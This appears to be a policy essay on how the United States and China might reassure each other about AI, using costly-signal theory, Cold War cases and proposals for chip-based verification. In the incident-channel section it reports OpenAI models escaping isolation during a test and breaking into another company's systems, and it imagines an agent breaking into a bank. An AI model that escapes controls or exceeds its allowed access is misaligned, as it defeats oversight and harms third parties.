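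Recruiting enough officials would be hard. With 1,249 participants, as in the experiment on research proposals, standard formulas suggest that researchers could reliably detect the vow's effect on a yes-or-no question only if it was at least about 8 percentage points. To learn whether the vow matters more when the rival is also building, they would need its effect to differ by about 16 points between the two conditions. Serving officials might also give cautious answers. They have all heard race talk for years, so one calm paragraph wouldn't create a group that had never heard it.

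A Chinese version would be more valuable, because the claim about self-fulfilling prophecy depends on how Beijing reacts. Researchers have surveyed the Chinese public on a related subject. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese officials would be much harder to reach and would have good reason to repeat the official line.

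Another approach would be to compare what China did after speeches that came without a new policy with what it did after policies that got little publicity. But the effects of policies are easier to trace. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American limits, so the effect of the rules is visible in the hardware. If a speech persuaded a committee in Beijing to approve a larger budget, nothing in the budget would show it. The comparison would therefore tend to miss even a large effect of words.

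Internal records could show whether officials were reacting to words or to deeds. The US government normally declassifies documents after 25 years, with many exceptions, so the papers behind the October 2022 chip controls should begin to appear in about 2047. The Chinese Communist Party has no such timetable for releasing Politburo records.

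## How have rivals convinced each other that they were not a threat?

Governments can't wait decades for a rival's archives to reveal its motives, so a state that only wants security has to convince its rival of that now. Peaceful speeches do little to convince, because a state planning aggression can make them too. In May 1935 Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany wanted peace, and less than ten months later he sent troops into the Rhineland. Reassurance, the deliberate attempt to convince a rival that one doesn't intend to exploit it, therefore depends mostly on actions.

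### Costly signals

Not every friendly action is convincing. Kydd's theory concerns the costly signal, an action that an expansionist state would lose too much by imitating. Suppose, for illustration, that an expansionist state would gain 3 by pretending to restrain itself and then exploiting a rival that believed it, while a security-seeking state would gain 2 from real mutual restraint. Either state would gain nothing by doing nothing.

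| Cost of the step | Expansionist state's result | Security seeker's result | Who takes the step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for both | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Both |
| 4 for the expansionist, 1 for the security seeker | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Only the security seeker |
| 4 for the expansionist, 3 for the security seeker | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Neither |

In the first row, a rival learns nothing from seeing the step, because either kind of state would take it. In the second, the step shows that the state taking it is a security seeker. Pulling tanks and bridging equipment back from a border could have this effect, because an expansionist government would have to give up the invasion it was planning, while a cautious one would lose only some of its ability to counter-attack.

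Real steps rarely distinguish security seekers from expansionist states perfectly, but they can still reassure a rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is a security seeker. It expects all security seekers to take a certain step, but only a quarter of expansionist states to do so. If the rival takes the step, the chance that it is a security seeker rises to about 86 per cent.

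### How large should the first step be?

Kydd also modelled reassurance as two rounds of the same game with different stakes. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out his argument in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. If very little is at stake in the first round, an expansionist state will cooperate to win trust, then cheat when more is at stake. If too much is at stake in the first round, even a security seeker will be afraid to cooperate. Kydd proved that there is always a range of stakes in between at which only security seekers cooperate, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

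But the range can be narrow. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, if each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, the first round has to matter at least two-thirds as much as the second and at most twice as much. If the chance is one in ten, the first round has to matter 20 to 25 per cent as much as the second. No government could measure the stakes that precisely. Realists of Mearsheimer's school call this the "Goldilocks problem".

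Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to two dollars a round. Each player knew their own type but only the odds of the other's. Security seekers made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much, so cooperation at the higher stakes was a better sign of good intentions. As the theory predicts, pairs of security seekers did best when the first-round stakes were middling. But when each had only a one-in-three chance of facing another security seeker, these pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar or two aren't governments, but the experiment gave the theory unusually favourable conditions, and mistrust still reduced cooperation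 more than the theory predicted.

Yoder and Haynes also respond to Acharya and Ramsay, whose proof that talk often can't stop fear from spreading covers only messages that require no sacrifice from the sender. A step that does require sacrifice might still reassure a rival when nobody would believe a promise.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical method long before Kydd's model. In October 1961 he told a student peace group that every move in the Cold War "induces a corresponding military reaction", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He hoped to use this habit of responding in kind to wind down the arms race. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* he called the method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

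One government announces a small step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise from its rival, and invites the rival to respond however it likes. The government can take a riskier step next if the rival reciprocates, and it stops if the rival takes advantage. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single mistake should be fatal.

A small step is also easier to fake. Suppose a government splits the step in the second row of the table into four equal parts, so that an expansionist state loses 1 on each part and a security seeker loses 0.25. If the rival lowered its guard only after all four, an expansionist state that pretended would lose 4 to gain 3. But if the rival relaxed after two, the pretender would lose only 2 for the same gain. Osgood's method therefore needs a patient rival, although one that is too patient may never reciprocate.

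Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a step large enough to reveal a state's motives will often leave it dangerously exposed. This is the third row of the table, where even a security seeker doesn't take the step. He also disagrees with the common view that reassurance is easiest when defence has the advantage and rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which Jervis called a doubly stable world. Every state there has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't reveal a state's motives, and a state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself. Montgomery thinks a state can reveal its motives safely only when rivals can tell the weapons apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

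### Four attempts during the Cold War

| | What the government gave up | How the rival read it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1955–60** | Announced cuts of more than half of an army of 5.7 million, on Soviet figures | As propaganda or modernisation in 1956; more seriously in 1960 | Khrushchev suspended the cuts in 1961 |
| **Kennedy's speech, 1963** | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, as long as others held back too | Khrushchev praised it | A hotline, a test ban treaty and some matching cutbacks |
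| **Nixon's renunciation, 1969** | All biological weapons | Soviet weapons scientists reportedly thought it was a trick | A treaty, and a larger secret Soviet programme |
| **Gorbachev's missile treaty and troop cuts, 1987–88** | 1,846 missiles, then 500,000 troops | With growing trust, but with doubts that it would last | The Cold War ended |

Khrushchev announced a cut of 640,000 troops in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses American archives to trace how US officials interpreted them. The cuts looked like a real sacrifice, because a huge army was the Soviet Union's main advantage in Europe, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed them for several reasons. Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so the Americans couldn't tell how much it was giving up. President Eisenhower thought the Soviets were only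 imitating his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and keeping a smaller army. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought Soviet farms and factories needed the men, and pointed out that a government could quickly recall trained soldiers if it had kept their weapons.

They were partly right. Soviet documents later put the army's authorised strength in 1955 at 4.8 million, about a million below the public figure. Khrushchev also had other uses for the cuts. In March 1956 he told the Danish prime minister that they would make it "hard for you to maintain NATO".

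In December 1959 Khrushchev proposed another large cut to the army in a private note to the Soviet leadership (*Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, 1959). He told his colleagues that the cut would not weaken the country's defences, because Soviet missiles could destroy any attacker, and that rivals who kept large armies would weaken their own economies. He also suggested part-time divisions, with weapons stored in depots, that could fly to Germany within days. This is close to what Dulles had feared. Yet Khrushchev also wrote, with no foreign audience to impress, that the country had no plans to attack anyone and that its enormous army frightened even honest people abroad who wanted to disarm. He seems to have been sincere, but he was giving up something he thought he could do without, so an expansionist leader with the same missiles might have made the same cut.

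In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a new cut of 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers. Bowen thinks American officials read this one correctly, because it was too large and too public to explain away and it plainly hurt the Soviet military. He argues from nine Cold War cases that officials believe a reassuring step when they see the other leader risking his political position to take it. It isn't obvious why angering the generals should hurt an expansionist leader more than a peaceful one, though their anger may suggest that the forces he is cutting matter. Still, the Americans remained suspicious of Soviet aims. In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the reductions, blaming a Western build-up over Berlin (Real Time 1960s, *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*).

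President Kennedy offered much less in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow on a test ban, according to *328. Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. He also said the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*.

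The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech* recounts that Khrushchev called the speech "the greatest speech by any American president since Roosevelt", and that within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. By 25 July they and Britain had agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. In the following months, according to Russia Matters, the United States and the Soviet Union announced cuts in military spending and in production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe, without negotiating the details.

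A pause in testing required little sacrifice and was easy to reverse, so in Kydd's terms it gave Khrushchev only a modest reason to change his mind about American motives. But it suited Osgood's method well, because the Soviet government could detect atmospheric tests from its own territory and could match the step at little risk. The two leaders had also just come close to nuclear war, so perhaps both already wanted a deal and Khrushchev mainly learned from the speech that Kennedy was ready for one. The results were limited. Both countries went on testing underground, and the Soviet Union built far more long-range missiles over the rest of the decade.

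President Nixon went further in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons, ordered the American stockpile destroyed and restricted research to defence. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better.

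The Soviets had some grounds for doubt. The United States had nuclear weapons and expected little from biological ones, so it gave up little of value by renouncing them. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. If Alibek is right that the Soviets didn't believe Nixon, inspections might have helped. But Soviet leaders may have wanted biological weapons anyway, in which case believing that the United States had given up its own would have made the weapons more attractive. Osgood's advice to stop when the rival takes advantage was little help here, because the American government didn't know the scale of the Soviet programme until defectors described it around 1990.

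Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the inspections that his predecessors had resisted. Under the treaty he signed with President Reagan in December 1987, both countries scrapped all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

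Some Americans responded much as Dulles had. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague" and noted that the Soviet bloc would still have more tanks, planes and artillery than NATO. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Sunny Day In January* reports that Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the Soviets were moving the tank troops to other units instead of disbanding them. The Pentagon pointed out that Khrushchev's cuts had been more drastic.

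Bowen finds that officials accepted Gorbachev's announcement of cuts as a sincere attempt at reassurance. They worried that he had taken so much political risk that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse the cuts, and hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991. By then, he had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, which an expansionist leader would have found much harder than signing a treaty.

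### Why did some attempts work better?

The results depended more on whether the rival could check a concession than on its size. Khrushchev announced cuts of more than six times as many troops as Gorbachev did in 1988, though Khrushchev suspended the last of his, and Kennedy gave up less than Nixon. The Soviets could detect an atmospheric test and American inspectors could count destroyed missiles, but Washington didn't know the size of Khrushchev's army and Moscow couldn't see inside American laboratories.

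Rivals also judged each conciliatory step by what else the other government was doing. In 1956 Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary less than six months after Khrushchev announced his second troop cut. In Bowen's account, Leonid Brezhnev helped convince the Americans that he was committed to the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons when he overrode his own foreign minister at the 1979 summit and granted President Carter a limit on bomber production. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off ratifying the treaty.

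Even a convincing step achieves little if the rival only asks for another. After the Soviet cuts of 1956, Eisenhower wanted to see "how far they will go" and made no matching offer. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each responded to the other's moves within weeks.

Scholars disagree about whether Gorbachev's signals ended the Cold War. Snyder (1988) traced his foreign policy to the need to reform the Soviet economy and to the interests of the educated reformers who supported him. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth later argued that economic decline had left Moscow with little choice but to retreat. If they are right, the troop cuts were a weaker signal than they appeared at the time, because an expansionist state that was running out of money might also cut its army, then resume expanding once it recovered. Americans may also have relaxed because the Soviet Union was weaker, rather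 than because they trusted it.

But decline doesn't force a government to make concessions. German leaders before 1914 also expected to fall behind, and they chose war. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989), a RAND study from December 1989, describes a struggle inside the Soviet leadership over how far and how fast to cut the military budget and how many troops to withdraw from Europe. That struggle suggests Soviet leaders still had choices.

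The timing also gives some support to those who credit the signals. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked him about the phrase, and he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". By then Gorbachev had signed the missile treaty but had not yet announced the troop cuts, and the Soviet army was still the largest in Europe. Reagan may have answered out of politeness, though, since he was a guest in the Kremlin.

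## Which reassuring steps are open to the United States and China on AI?

In the late 1980s American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles. Few steps on AI can be verified this way, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its work is civilian or military. A government could also delete a model in front of foreign inspectors and keep a copy on a portable drive.

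Foreign officials also have to work out whom a company speaks for. When Anthropic put off training its next model in 2026, a Chinese official could have interpreted the delay as American restraint, or as one company's choice, which its competitors would exploit.

In *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) sort costly signals about AI into four kinds. The first is a public promise that leaders would be embarrassed to break. The second is a cost paid up front, such as building testing facilities. The third is a cost paid in instalments, such as accounting for the chips in a country's data centres year after year. The fourth is a cost that the sender can later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

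Their main corporate example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. They thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. (Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.) But the delay was a signal to other companies, and Beijing could learn very little from it about what the American government would do with a powerful model.

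The steps that people most often propose differ a good deal in what they would cost and how much a rival could see:

| Step | Cost to a security seeker | Cost to an expansionist state | Can the rival see it? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softer public language | Very low | Very low | Yes, but not whether the speaker means it | Mixed |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Very low | Very low | Hardly at all | Agreed in 2024; a vaguer promise on other military action in 2026 |
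| Reporting serious AI incidents | Embarrassment and some lost secrets | Higher if a report exposes a secret programme | It sees the reports but not the omissions | Channel agreed in September |
| Shared safety testing | Low for methods, higher for results | Much the same | Partly | On the agenda for the new dialogue |
| Limits on large training runs | Delay and intrusive inspections | Its chance of a secret sprint | Perhaps, with tools still in development | Neither government has accepted any |
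| Looser American chip controls | A smaller lead, and the risk of arming an expansionist China | The lead it hoped to exploit | Yes | Tightened in November |

### Softer language

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in Asia. Two weeks earlier, Washington had tightened its chip controls. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that on 4 December Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Guo was discussing export controls, not answering Colby, but his remarks gave no sign that Colby's tone had softened Beijing's view of the policy.

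At a press conference on 20 November, President Trump said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His administration now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", as its name for AI in general. The new name is unhelpful because elsewhere the term means AI far more capable than any human, so an American remark about ordinary competition can now sound like a bid for a decisive strategic advantage.

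Trump would give up little by dropping the slogan, so doing so would reveal little about American aims. It could still help people at lower levels. Samm Sacks told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents only had to "create political space" by admitting that AI endangers both countries. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan wanted this kind of space.

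### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up anything he wanted, since even a very aggressive leader would rather start a nuclear war himself than have software do it. The promise therefore doesn't distinguish an expansionist state from one that only wants security. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, so neither could tell if an officer who is formally in charge simply approves whatever the computer recommends.

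The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 went further, at least in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In China's account, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese side did not mention specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

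A precise promise to keep people in control of strikes would require an army to give up more than the nuclear promise does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. An army with that plan would lose some speed if it made a person confirm each strike. Unfortunately, a cautious army that feared a faster opponent would give up about as much, and neither could tell from outside whether the other was keeping its word.

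### The incident channel and the dialogue

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May. Four months later, the Associated Press found little progress. The first session then took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

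On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on artificial intelligence. According to both accounts, another meeting was due by the end of November, and United Daily News later reported the date as 27 November. It is not clear whether that meeting took place.

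Because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks, it has the attention of senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stall it.

The case for the incident channel became stronger in July, when OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. Suppose an American AI agent next breaks into a Chinese bank's computers, and Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. The Americans warn them that the agent escaped by accident, but an attacker might say the same. If the Americans would send that warning after 80 per cent of accidents and 40 per cent of attacks, it lowers the chance of an attack only to about 18 per cent. If they could send the warning with supporting technical records after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, receiving both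 would lower it to about 5 per cent. The channel will therefore be much more useful if the two governments agree in advance on what evidence to send.

Crisis communication also depends on someone answering the call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Military contacts have improved since then, with talks on crisis communications in Washington and on unsafe encounters in Shanghai in November 2026. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

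### Shared safety testing

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). A state's willingness to discuss testing doesn't reveal its motives, because an expansionist state would also want its AI to obey orders. Both countries could still benefit from the exchange, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in either country could do damage in the other.

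A test of how well a model finds software flaws would show a rival how advanced the model is, and perhaps how to attack with it. The Fudan University institute director who wrote about "hegemonic anxiety" in the Global Times suggests a safer subject, which is whether AI agents exceed the permissions their users gave them. Researchers could compare ways to measure this without exchanging models. Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin three days before the planned November meeting, wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a bigger step, because such rules could delay a release.

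### Counting chips and checking training runs

Software is easy to hide, but training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection system based on these chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run, which inspectors could use to check how it had produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large secret stock.

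Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 50, they have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, that chance falls to 39 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent.

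Sampling can't find chips that aren't on the register. Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, so tracking is poor even for American products. China is also moving to its own chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on them, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American officials can ask Nvidia where its chips went, but they have no such arrangement with Huawei. The export controls therefore make a later agreement harder for Americans to verify, because they push Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers.

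Governments can learn some things about each other's AI development without permission. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, energy use, and customs and financial records among the ways to look for an undeclared data centre. These methods could reveal a very large secret site, but not what a known site was training.

To verify an agreement on AI, inspectors would need equipment that both governments trusted, and Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. If a country defeated one approach, another might still detect the violation. But many of these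 tools don't exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a country determined to cheat.

A limit on the computing power used for training would also weaken over time. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a legal training run three years after the limit took effect could match one that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power.

A verified limit would reveal more about a state's intentions than any other step in the table, because an expansionist state would have to give up its secret sprint. It is also the step the two governments are least ready for.

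### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, says the United States can neither trust China nor verify its promises. He told Fox News that the Cold War was different because verification was possible then, and that China had "already rejected" a slower pace. He is right that nobody today could be confident of detecting violations of a limit on training runs.

His comparison with the Cold War is less convincing. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out rather than wait until they could verify everything.

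Even imperfect verification can make up for some of the missing trust. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4, a mutual race 2, and holding back against a racer 0. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to respond, in which case both countries race and get 2. Cheating alone is then worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. Holding back against a cheat is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the agreement, restraint is worth 4p + 1.6(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.6p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above about 22 per cent. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats in time, p has to exceed two-thirds.

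These numbers are invented, and what counts as "early enough" depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress became so fast that a few weeks were decisive, finding a violation after two months would be too late. A large lead would give the United States more time to respond. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and Trump says the United States is ahead of everybody. If they believe this, they should be less worried about a short period of Chinese cheating than Sacks is.

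In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that some steps need neither trust nor verification. They say the United States and China have the same self-interested reasons to stop an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through shared software and supply chains, and neither would have to share its best models or slow down. They acknowledge that reporting a failure hurts whoever reports it and may show attackers where to strike.

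In Chow's article, former American officials argue for talks on more self-interested grounds, saying that Washington would learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

None of this would limit how powerful either country's AI becomes. Steps that need no trust can help people who mainly fear an accident a good deal, but they offer very little to those who fear that the rival will win.

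### Slowing down while staying ahead

In his September essay, Dario Amodei tried to address both fears. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. He would still keep the chip restrictions and the democracies' lead. In an interview, he said the long-term aim was to agree with China on "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", which he said would probably be very difficult.

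Beijing understandably read this as a plan to preserve American dominance. An American government might make the same proposal whether it wanted only security or wanted to dominate China, so Chinese leaders can't infer its aim from the proposal. The Fudan scholar has a similar worry about AI arms control in general, that its language could "package unilateral constraints" and write today's technological gap into international rules.

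In the assurance game's original table, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each country, and restraint was China's better choice only if p was above two-thirds. If restraint means staying behind, China may value it at only 3.5, and p then has to exceed 0.8. At a value of 3, restraint is never the better choice, however much China trusts the United States. Amodei has the opposite concern, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. If each government sees the other's lead this way, they are in Jervis's deep security dilemma, and better communication won't resolve it.

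Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin "only after" the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. This may have been an excuse for delay, but the United States could meet the condition at modest risk. Evaluators inside Anthropic would help a little, although they are there by the company's choice. A law that made American companies delay unsafe models would be stronger evidence, because a government planning to race ahead would not want to bind its own developers. Foreigners can also read American statutes and follow American court cases. Chinese law would be less convincing to Americans, who would find it harder to see whether the Party was enforcing it.

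Beijing has proposed its own restriction on exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack. Enforcing it would make other countries safer, but it wouldn't show much about China's intentions, because an expansionist state would also be happy to keep such tools for itself.

Washington could also relax its chip export controls in stages as China opened its data centres to inspectors. China would get something in return for accepting a limit, and Americans would know where the chips were. But the United States may have less to offer each year. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own supply, and Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if Americans won't sell it any.
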